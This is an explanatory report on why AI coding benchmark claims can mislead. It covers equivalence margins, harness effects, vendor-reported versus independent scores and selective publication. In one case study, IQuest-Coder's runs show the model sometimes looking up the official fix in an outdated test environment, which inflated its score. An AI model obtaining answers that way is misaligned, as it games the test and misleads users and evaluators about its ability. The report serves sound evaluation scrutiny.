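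| Margin | Tasks needed, with one run each |
|---|---|
| ±1 point | 7,543 |
| ±2 points | 1,886 |
| ±3 points | 839 |
| ±5 points | 302 |
| ±8.7 points | 100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. More tasks are also needed when the models disagree more often, as models in the middle of the range tend to do. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 22% of the legal questions, and at that rate a margin of 5 points requires 545 tasks. Even more are needed if the models aren't exactly equal.

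Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model (a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model) was about as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance. Claims that a cheap coding model matches an expensive one also assert that two models are about equally good, and "frontier-level" has no agreed margin either.

The margin has to be set before the results are known, because otherwise a company can choose one that its model happens to meet. It should also be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with 3 and 7. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were known, and labels that analysis exploratory. On FrontierCode Main, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scores 8.0 points above Opus 4.7, so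 a margin of 8 points could treat successive versions as interchangeable, and even 5 points is more than half that difference.

On a large benchmark, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. The 5% threshold can also exaggerate small differences in the evidence. Kotawala describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximate McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054.

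### Small gaps on many benchmarks

A defender of benchmark tables could reply that nobody relies on just one benchmark. If a model is slightly ahead on many benchmarks, luck is an unlikely explanation, even if no single lead is statistically significant.

Wang describes a way to combine results from several benchmarks. The method divides each gap by its standard error to get a z-score, adds the z-scores, and divides the total by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If one model leads by one standard error on each of four benchmarks, the result is 4/√4, or 2, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

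Wang found that for many benchmarks, with one run per task, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the three benchmarks in the SWE-1.7 table, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of the difference of about 4.9 points on FrontierCode Main, 4.1 on Terminal-Bench (roughly 90 tasks) and 2.4 on SWE-Bench Multilingual (300 tasks). The z-scores below are positive where SWE-1.7 leads.

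| SWE-1.7 compared with | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | Multilingual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | −0.86 | −1.32 | −2.75 | −2.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | −0.66 | +0.42 | −0.22 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | +2.49 | +2.15 | +1.79 | +3.71 |

The three columns together are good evidence that SWE-1.7 is behind Opus 4.8 on this kind of test, though the FrontierCode column alone is not. They are even better evidence that Cognition's training improved on Kimi K2.7 Code. They show no clear difference between SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5.

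Combining benchmarks can also support a claim that two models are about equal. SWE-1.7 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 0.8 points across the three benchmarks, with a standard error of about 2.3, so the 90% interval runs from −4.5 to +2.9. If Cognition had announced in advance that it would test for an average difference of less than 5 points, the claim would have passed. The same claim about Opus 4.8 would have failed, because the interval for that comparison runs from −9.1 to −1.7. An average can hide opposite results on different benchmarks, so passing the test would show that the models are close on average, but not on each kind of work.

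Results from several benchmarks add up in this way only if the benchmarks contain different tasks. A lead on both FrontierCode Main and Extended is largely the same lead counted twice. SWE-bench Verified and Lite also overlap, with 93 tasks in common.

To rule out cherry-picking, the combination must also include every benchmark the company ran, or a set it chose beforehand. Cognition chose which results to publish, and any selection would presumably have favoured SWE-1.7. That could have inflated SWE-1.7's lead over Kimi K2.7 Code, but it can't explain why SWE-1.7 trails Opus 4.8.

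Adding up z-scores is a better way to compare two models across benchmarks than counting wins, which ignores whether each gap is statistically significant. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks and trails by 2.5 points on a third, which has 5,000 questions. Only the 2.5-point gap is significant.

Finally, the errors have to be random. If one model gets a better harness or more time on every benchmark, that advantage doesn't average out. The z-scores add up just as they would for a better model, and each additional benchmark makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

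## Whether the rival models were tested under the same conditions

The fifth premise behind a frontier-level claim is that the models in a results table had comparable instructions, tools and limits, so that differences in score come from the models themselves.

### How a harness can turn a pass into a failure

At every step of an agent's work, the harness determines what input the model receives, which actions it can take and whether it can continue. Each of these design choices can affect the result.

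Even instructions that look trivial can affect a model's score. In its SWE-bench evaluation, Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader uses the original tests.

Better tools can also raise a score. Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) reports that the developers of SWE-agent, an early harness, improved GPT-4 Turbo's results by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. Document format has a similar effect. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when it read the pages as images. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1% when it read extracted text, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

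A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, many harnesses replace the earlier steps with a summary, which may omit why a previous fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an alternative in which Codex, the company's coding harness, lets the model keep notes and search the earlier text.

Limits on time, turns and computing power can stop a model that would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a recent version of ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, with a limit of 300 turns. OpenAI notes that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when fewer runs were cut short. Anthropic describes the versions of Terminal-Bench before 4.0 as very sensitive to time limits and computing resources, and the SWE-1.7 launch table uses version 2.1.

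Finally, the harness needs a rule for whether to retry a run that breaks off, resume it or record a failure. Fable 5.1's safety filters sometimes interrupt a task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic scored interrupted tasks as zero. On most other benchmarks, a different Claude model took over.

### Evidence from the SWE-bench leaderboard

Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified's public results to compare submissions that ran the same model in different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. For models with at least two harnesses, the median range was 15.6 points. The top thirty systems on the leaderboard are within 8.8 points of each other.

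The leaderboard data suggest that subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness would not make the scores comparable, because a harness's advantage depends on the model. A harness called EPAM AI/Run led SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM AI/Run and another harness, Agentless, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues could make nine such comparisons, and six showed a significant dependence on the model after correction for multiple tests.

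These figures don't prove that the harnesses caused the differences, since nobody assigned harnesses to models at random. The leaderboard data include 34 identifiable harnesses and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs, and the teams chose which pairs to submit. A skilled team may write a better harness and also spend more time adapting it to one model. Harnesses also change over time. Three submissions of EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so results can vary almost as much under a single harness name as across all nine. More than half of the submissions on Verified didn't have a single usable label for their model.

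### Controlled comparisons

Two studies from October 2026 avoid most of these problems by running every selected model in every selected harness. Zhao and colleagues tested three open models in six harnesses on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Every run used the same hardware and grader and was capped at 262,144 generated tokens. The table shows how many tasks each model-harness pair solved.

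| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Agentless | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 39 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 23 | 51 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 17 | 31 | 27 |

Qwen's results span 44 points across the harnesses, Devstral's 37 and GLM's 28. SWE-agent ties for first among the harnesses when running GLM but comes fifth when running Qwen. The top model also depends on the harness, with Qwen scoring highest of the three in four harnesses and GLM in the other two.

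Devstral's results are the most relevant to vendors' claims because Mistral AI developed the model with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. GLM beats Devstral in five of the six harnesses, by between 1 and 27 tasks, but Devstral leads by 12 in OpenHands. Someone who saw only the OpenHands results would rank the two models incorrectly for the other five harnesses. With one run per task, leads of a few tasks could be luck, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a swing from 27 tasks behind to 12 ahead.

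Zhao and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover and Agentless without their usual patch-testing steps, which probably lowered their scores. Across the other four harnesses, which let the model choose each action, scores still vary by 41 points for Qwen, 32 for Devstral and 9 for GLM. The researchers also adjusted some harnesses' limits when runs took too long, and the limits aren't equivalent across harnesses.

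All three models are fairly small, and a stronger model might cope better with an unfamiliar harness. Even a small model can be less sensitive than these. Qwen's developers reported scores between 70.6% and 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified across three harnesses. A wide range between harnesses is therefore a common risk, but its size varies by model.

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues tested four harnesses with each of four models on six benchmarks. They gave each pair the same tool permissions, budgets and stopping rules, but kept each harness's own prompts and way of managing context. OpenCode did best overall, though the ranking of harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark.

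### One common harness, or each model in its best

One of two defensible designs is to run every model in the same harness. The public leaderboard for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, does this with mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI's SWE-bench evaluation does it by default with its own simple loop. This design measures how well the models work with a given set of tools, which is close to what people mean by comparing models.

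No harness suits every model equally. A shared harness favours models trained with similar tools, and a very simple one can understate the ability of a model that needs better support. Epoch AI reduces the problem by providing one file-editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, but a model from a third company may not have been trained with either. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, so it retested the main models and leaves the older results out of its default graph.

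The other design is to run each model in the harness that suits it best, usually its maker's own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic compares Claude models in Claude Code with a leaderboard result for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Opus 5 leads Sol by 52.3% to 37.3%. A buyer can see from this which product does better on the benchmark, but not how much of the 15-point gap comes from the models rather than the harnesses. The design favours companies that can afford to build and tune a good harness. A company that tries several harnesses and keeps the best also benefits from some luck, as it does when it chooses among reasoning efforts in the same way.

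The two designs can lead to opposite rankings. When both models run in mini-SWE-agent, GLM-4.7-Flash beats Devstral-Small by 49 tasks to 22, but when each runs in its best harness, Devstral-Small wins by 54 to 51.

A comparison is misleading when a company tests its own model and its rivals in a harness built for its own model, then presents the results as each model's best. Data from Zhang and colleagues show how much this could matter. On the 45 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, its maker's harness, scores 35 points higher than MiniMax M3 in the same harness, more than double MiniMax's score. Its lead over MiniMax M3 in OpenCode is less than 3 points. Both figures are correct, and the first is a fair comparison for someone who has already decided to use Codex CLI, but it would be a poor basis for calling MiniMax half as capable.

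### Four launch tables in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models and published a DeepSWE score for each:

| New model | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |

As Marie points out, these figures come from separate experiments, although listing them together makes them look like a ranking with Meta in first place. Anthropic averaged five trials and did not name the harness. OpenAI tested its models in its research environment or through its API, and reported the highest score across reasoning efforts. The 73.7% for Google's model appears in the software company Vellum's copy of the launch table. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* makes the comparison in words, saying that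 the model outperforms "most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists 75.4% for its own model and 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta ran Muse Spark in mini-SWE-agent and took the rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, which uses the same harness. Meta's row therefore approximates a common-harness comparison reasonably well, even though it combines two sources. The 1.4-point lead is equivalent to fewer than two of the 113 tasks, which is too small a difference to establish a winner.

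Fable 5.1's deficit is larger, at 8 points or about nine tasks, but the cause is unclear. The model may be weaker, or the harness may suit it less well. Anthropic also found that some of Fable 5.1's solutions were valid but failed because they were more thorough than the hidden tests allowed.

The rivals' columns in such tables often combine results from different sources. Google's methodology, as Marie describes it, uses other companies' self-reported results by default, the public leaderboard for DeepSWE, and Anthropic's announcement for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* had set out the same default for an earlier model. Anthropic likewise takes most rivals' figures from their makers or from leaderboards. OpenAI's table gives Fable 5.1 the same 67.4% that Anthropic had published. Marie also noticed that the table's Terminal-Bench row repeated four of Anthropic's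 figures, although OpenAI now lists different numbers for two of them.

### One model, several scores

Copying scores between tables is safe only if the benchmark's name refers to the same test in each. Two benchmarks in the September tables, AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0, show how far apart the results can be. AutomationBench tests business workflows, and OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. The OSWorld figures below include partial credit.

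| Benchmark and table | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% | 7.3 |
| AutomationBench, OpenAI | 26.9% | 18.1% | 8.8 |
| AutomationBench, Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% | 3.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic | 75.4% | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI | 70.2% | 65.7% | 4.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Meta | 68.3% | 62.7% | 5.6 |

Different test conditions partly explain the OSWorld difference. Anthropic used the benchmark's August 2026 tasks with later corrections, including fixes to the setup and grading that it had reported to the benchmark's creators. It warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. OpenAI used the official settings on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on that subset is 2.4 points above Opus 5's score in the same table, but 2.8 points below the score that Anthropic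 gives Opus 5. Comparing each company's figure for its own model would therefore put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, reversing the order in that table.

The AutomationBench scores are harder to reconcile. Opus 5 scores 23 points higher in Meta's table than in Anthropic's, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 27 points higher. These similar increases for two rival companies' models suggest a difference that affects every model, such as another version of the benchmark, a more generous scoring rule or a larger budget. Special tuning for one model is less likely. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, slightly below its score for Opus 5. Compared with Anthropic's 26.9% for Opus 5, Muse Spark 1.3 would appear to lead by almost 23 points.

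Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol in every table that includes both, and the gap between them varies much less from table to table than their scores do. Models in the same table have usually been tested under more similar conditions than models in different tables, so comparisons within a table are more reliable, unless a row combines results from different test setups.

Models tested on the same benchmark version can still receive different instructions. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. Changing a file outside the task's scope counts as a failure, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made more such changes at higher reasoning efforts. Telling the model to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic published the scores obtained with the official instructions. OpenAI gave Astra an extra message that included "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity."

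OpenAI says it did not optimise the message's wording for the benchmark, and that the message resembles part of what Astra receives in Codex. Someone using Astra in Codex would get similar guidance, so the score is defensible as a native-harness result. But OpenAI didn't publish a score without the message, so Astra's 2.4-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come from the instructions, a difference between the models, or both.

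### When quoting a rival is fairer than testing it

Marie argues that quoting a rival model's published score can still be better than rerunning the model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup, provided that the source is clear and the test is the same. The rival's maker knows which tools and settings suit its model and wants a high score. A company that reruns the model knows less about it and has less reason to fix a problem that lowers a competitor's score.

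Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first Muse Spark model, omits the score of xAI's Grok 4.2 on a benchmark that requires models to give the coordinates of buttons and other elements on a screen. Meta suspected that its setup used a different coordinate system from the one Grok expected. Publishing the score would have made a mismatch in format look like weak visual perception. In a similar case, Anthropic found that a grader for computer-aided design rejected valid shapes from GPT-5.5 because of how the model had written them, and changed the grader to accept them.

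For that first Muse Spark model, Meta generally reported the higher of a rival's published score and the score from its own rerun. But on coding and agent benchmarks, it used the published score and ran its own test only if none existed. It acknowledged that its tools and instructions might not suit the other companies' models. This policy protects rivals against a bad rerun, and taking the higher of two scores gives them a slight advantage.

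When a company quotes a rival's published result, it can end up comparing its new model, tested with the latest harness and at the highest effort, with a months-old result obtained at a lower effort. The mismatch can also favour the rival. Google's table quotes Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, and if Google tested Gemini on the unmodified tasks, Opus 5 had the easier conditions.

A company that runs all the models itself can at least check its setup by trying to reproduce scores that its rivals or a leaderboard have already published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic got 52.3% for Opus 5, against 51.8% on the public leaderboard, and 42.0% for Fable 5, against 44.5%. This was an easy check because Anthropic was running its own models in its own harness. A similar match for a competitor's model would be good evidence that the setup wasn't lowering that model's score.

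### The conditions behind the SWE-1.7 table

Cognition's launch table for SWE-1.7 lists models and scores but not harnesses, so readers can't tell from it whether Cognition used a common harness, each model's own or a mixture. The choice of harness may also differ between columns.

The FrontierCode scores probably all come from Cognition, which runs that private benchmark itself. The other two benchmarks are public, so Cognition could have quoted some of those results from elsewhere. It may have done so for Cursor's Composer 2.5, whose 71.6% on SWE-Bench Multilingual in the table is exactly the score Cursor got when it blocked access to the solutions. GPT-5.5's score matches neither of Cursor's results for that model, and a single match could easily be a coincidence. But if Cognition did copy Composer's score, the column may compare a result from a strict test with results from more lenient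 ones.

If Cognition ran every model in its own harness, the FrontierCode column would be useful to customers choosing a model inside Devin, which also offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It would be weaker evidence for the broader claim of "frontier intelligence", especially if SWE-1.7 was trained in that harness. Some of its 12.2-point lead over Kimi K2.7 Code might then come from practice with Cognition's tools, much as Devstral did unusually well in OpenHands. If Cognition instead ran each model in its maker's harness, the column would compare products, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would have been tested in the conditions most likely to suit them.

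A one-point harness advantage would be enough to change the order of SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5, and a five-point advantage would erase Opus 4.8's lead or more than double it. Effects of that size are small compared with those in the controlled studies, though those studies tested other models. Cognition could measure the effect directly by running all three models both in its own harness and in a neutral one such as mini-SWE-agent. If the gaps stayed about the same, the choice of harness would matter little for Cognition's claim.

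## Vendor-reported results and independent replication

The sixth premise behind a frontier-level claim is that other people could obtain the same number. Most figures in launch tables are vendor-reported, meaning the company that makes or sells the model published them. In an independent replication, a party with no stake in the result tests the same claim with a new measurement. There are several degrees of verification between the two, and each requires readers to take a different amount on trust.

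### Degrees of verification

| Who ran the model | Whose benchmark | Example | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor's own, with private tasks | SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 | The tasks, the grading and the runs |
| The vendor | A public one | SWE-1.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The runs |
| The benchmark's owner | Its own, public | The SWE-bench team's runs in mini-SWE-agent | The owner's setup |
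| A party with no stake | A public one | Vals AI's runs on SWE-bench Verified | That party's setup |
| A party with no stake, which also publishes its logs | A public one | The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs | Very little |

Launch posts often include scores on a company's private benchmark. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which lists a score of 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it built the benchmark. Readers can conclude only that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on tasks that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

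Outsiders can read a public benchmark's tasks and grading code, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Until someone does, readers have only the vendor's word for the score. SWE-rebench, which introduces a benchmark of newly collected tasks, objects that individual teams usually run SWE-bench and report the results themselves, with no mechanism for independent verification.

The SWE-bench team partly fills this gap. Its leaderboard marks the runs that the team performed or checked directly. The team tested the current models in February 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they did not come from the AI companies themselves.

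An outside evaluator can do the same. In Vals AI's final SWE-bench Verified results, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, all using mini-SWE-agent. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's SWE-bench page also marks the results its team has reproduced and lets anyone download the traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did. A reader who doubts a pass can see how the agent achieved it without paying for another run.

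Independence and openness don't always go together. A vendor can publish every log of its own runs, while an outside evaluator can publish only a percentage. Independent evaluation can expose errors that published logs don't reveal, and vice versa.

### Where the SWE-1.7 result stands

Cognition trained SWE-1.7, owns FrontierCode, keeps the benchmark's tasks private and runs the grader. Outside maintainers wrote the tasks, but a Cognition researcher reviewed every one. Cognition has a conflict of interest because it benefits from a high score and controls most of what determines that score. This is a good reason to want an outside check, but it is not evidence that Cognition manipulated the result, and the company did publish a table in which Opus 4.8 beats its model on all three benchmarks.

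A conflict of interest can affect a score even if everyone involved is honest. Pan and colleagues wrote that Cognition had been refining its principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and was now applying them in training SWE-1.7. A model trained on one company's idea of good code should do well when the same company grades it. Customers who share Cognition's idea of good code would benefit from this training, but others might not.

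If this home advantage were large, Cognition's training should have helped more on FrontierCode than on other benchmarks. SWE-1.7 beats Kimi K2.7 Code, the model it came from, by more points on FrontierCode (12.2) than on Terminal-Bench (8.8) or SWE-Bench Multilingual (4.3), but Kimi scored only 30.1% on FrontierCode, which left much more room to improve. As a share of the points Kimi was missing, SWE-1.7 gained 17% on FrontierCode, 32% on Terminal-Bench and 16% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. This is a rough check because Cognition reported all three results, but it shows no sign of an unusual gain on the company's own benchmark.

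Two outside organisations publish FrontierCode results. Epoch AI copies its version 1.1 figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement, and it labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Its data export lists the harness used for each model. These include Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, so Cognition seems not to have run every model in its own harness.

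The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode itself. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it added the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 to its index in October 2026 and replaced them in November with the 132 tasks of version 2.0. It makes three attempts at each task and uses GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to judge the answers against the rubric. The tasks, tests, rubrics and checks for cheating are still Cognition's. Such runs could reveal a mistake in how Cognition ran a model, but they would reproduce any bias in its choice of tasks or criteria.

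The methodology mentions neither SWE-1.7 nor its successor SWE-2, and neither model appears to have an independent FrontierCode score. The 42.3% FrontierCode score therefore has the lowest degree of verification. Outsiders could check the other two columns of the launch table with less help from Cognition, because Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Multilingual are public and Cognition released SWE-1.7 in a command-line version of Devin.

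### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A company can mislead readers with accurate scores if it runs many tests and publishes only the best result. This bias can come from choosing among benchmark subsets, levels of reasoning effort or versions of a model. By the end of training, a developer usually has several versions that differ in their final training steps or settings.

Choosing the best version is also an ordinary way to improve a product, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose a company tests ten versions whose true scores typically differ by 3 points, and luck typically moves each measured score by 1.4 points. On average, the winner will score 5.1 points above the typical version, with about 4.2 points coming from real improvement on these tasks and 0.9 from luck. A reader who sees only the final score can't separate the two and doesn't know how many versions the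 company tried.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, similar to a chess rating. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the arena and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found none from academic labs.

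To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of the Aya-Vision-8B model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But noise alone is enough for selective reporting to inflate a score. Publishing the higher of two such scores would add 6 points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 would add about 22.

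LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This estimate is lower mainly because so many votes make each score more precise. Between otherwise equal models, an 11-point gain would raise one model's share of wins from 50% to 51.6%.

Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains from a simulation, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily and that this spread determines the result. The two figures support this, since the first requires versions that typically differ by about 65 points and the second by about 27. The simulation shows that selection inflates scores, but it does not reliably estimate by how much.

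The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any company may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that few companies knew this, and they recommend a cap, such as three private versions at a time. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena and disclosed this, and LMArena was defending its own site.

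On LMArena, the bias fades as new users vote on the released model. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. A coding benchmark doesn't collect new results this way, so an inflated score in a launch post goes uncorrected until someone runs the model again.

The most helpful recommendation is for companies to publish every score, including those from versions they never released and from benchmarks they ran but left out of their tables. Readers could then count the attempts and correct for them.

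### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A launch figure can be far from an outside measurement even if both are accurate, as an example from mathematics shows. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every other available model solved less than 2% of the problems. According to BusinessGhana, he added that o3 could get over 25% in internal testing "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computation for each answer.

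OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch AI tested it and got around 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates this result to 18 April.

At least three things had changed between the two tests. The model was a different version, tuned by OpenAI for chat and use in products, as Dataconomy reports. It also had less computation available than the December version, and Epoch AI used a different selection of FrontierMath problems. Because these changed together, the two percentages alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed to the difference in scores. Someone would have to test the released model on the original problems, then raise the computation, then swap the model.

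The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later found, but Chen's remark and the news coverage focused on the higher score, 25%. Epoch AI's test therefore didn't disprove the 25% score, but it showed that customers could not expect it from the model they could use.

Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had sponsored the benchmark and that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know these details. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI held back for independent tests.

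Those ties gave Epoch AI a reason to please OpenAI, yet it published a figure less than half of what OpenAI had advertised. For FrontierCode too, a financial interest should be disclosed and makes a second measurement more valuable, but it doesn't show whether a result is wrong or in which direction.

### IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench Verified

In the second case, outsiders corrected a score without running the model. IQuestLab, the AI research division of a Chinese hedge fund, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models on 1 January 2026. It said that one of them, with only 40 billion parameters, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a remarkable result for a model that anyone could download.

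IQuestLab had also published the records of its runs. Outsiders read them and found that the model had sometimes looked up the official fix. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) explains that the company had used an outdated copy of the test environment, in which the model could access later versions of the projects' code. IQuestLab repeated the evaluation in the current official environment and lowered the score to 76.2%. AiCybr's review appeared three days after the release and already includes the correction.

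The revision amounts to a net loss of 26 of the 500 tasks. Its effect on the comparison with leading models was larger than that suggests, as the figures in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, make clear:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder, as first announced | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
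| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% |
| IQuest-Coder, corrected | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |

IQuest-Coder would have beaten all five of these commercial models with its first score, but it beats none of them with the corrected one. The correction did less to weaken the claim that it is among the best downloadable models, since no other such model in the report scores above 74.6%.

The error was probably not deliberate, since IQuestLab published the runs that revealed it. IQuestLab's own checks missed that the score was 5 points too high, but outsiders caught the error within days because they could read the runs. If the company had released only the percentage, finding the error would have required a full rerun, and a rerun in the same faulty environment could have produced the same wrong score.

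The corrected 76.2% is also vendor-reported. Yang and colleagues list it for two versions of the model, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The two versions also have identical scores on two other benchmarks, 62.5% and 73.9%, although they are more than 20 points apart on Terminal-Bench. Three exact matches between differently trained models are unlikely, so some of one version's scores may have been copied from the other's. Task-by-task results for both versions would show whether they were.

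### How closely outside reruns match

Simply counting how often outside reruns agree with vendors' scores would give a misleading picture of how reliable those scores are, because outsiders rarely use the vendor's exact setup. In its reruns of SWE-bench Verified, for example, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, blocks internet access and removes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. It also lets a model use up to 2 million tokens per task, not counting text that the model rereads from storage. A vendor's setup may differ on all of these points.

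Epoch AI's own scores also rose after its upgrade in February 2026. Anyone who had compared a vendor's figure with Epoch AI's older result would have blamed the vendor for a gap that Epoch AI had partly caused.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, dealt with this problem by first trying to reproduce a published result. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's figures for three GPT-5.4 models with two reruns. One used Codex, OpenAI's harness, and the other used Terminus 2, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line.

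| Model | OpenAI's figure | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

In Codex, all three reruns scored lower than OpenAI's figures, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. If both sides ran each of the 731 public tasks once, random variation between runs would typically account for a difference of 1.3 to 1.8 points. A single gap of 3 points could therefore be chance, but three gaps in the same direction, averaging 2.3 points, are harder to explain by chance. CAIS had also applied several fixes to the benchmark's setup before testing, which may have changed the scores.

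A difference of 2 or 3 points is enough to change a close ranking, though it matters little to someone deciding whether GPT-5.4 is a capable coding model. The mini model scored 2 points higher than the nano model in OpenAI's figures but 1.4 points lower in the Codex rerun.

Someone who had seen only the Terminus 2 results would have concluded that OpenAI had overstated its scores by 7 to 16 points. Most of that gap comes from the change of harness, which lowers the smaller models' scores the most.

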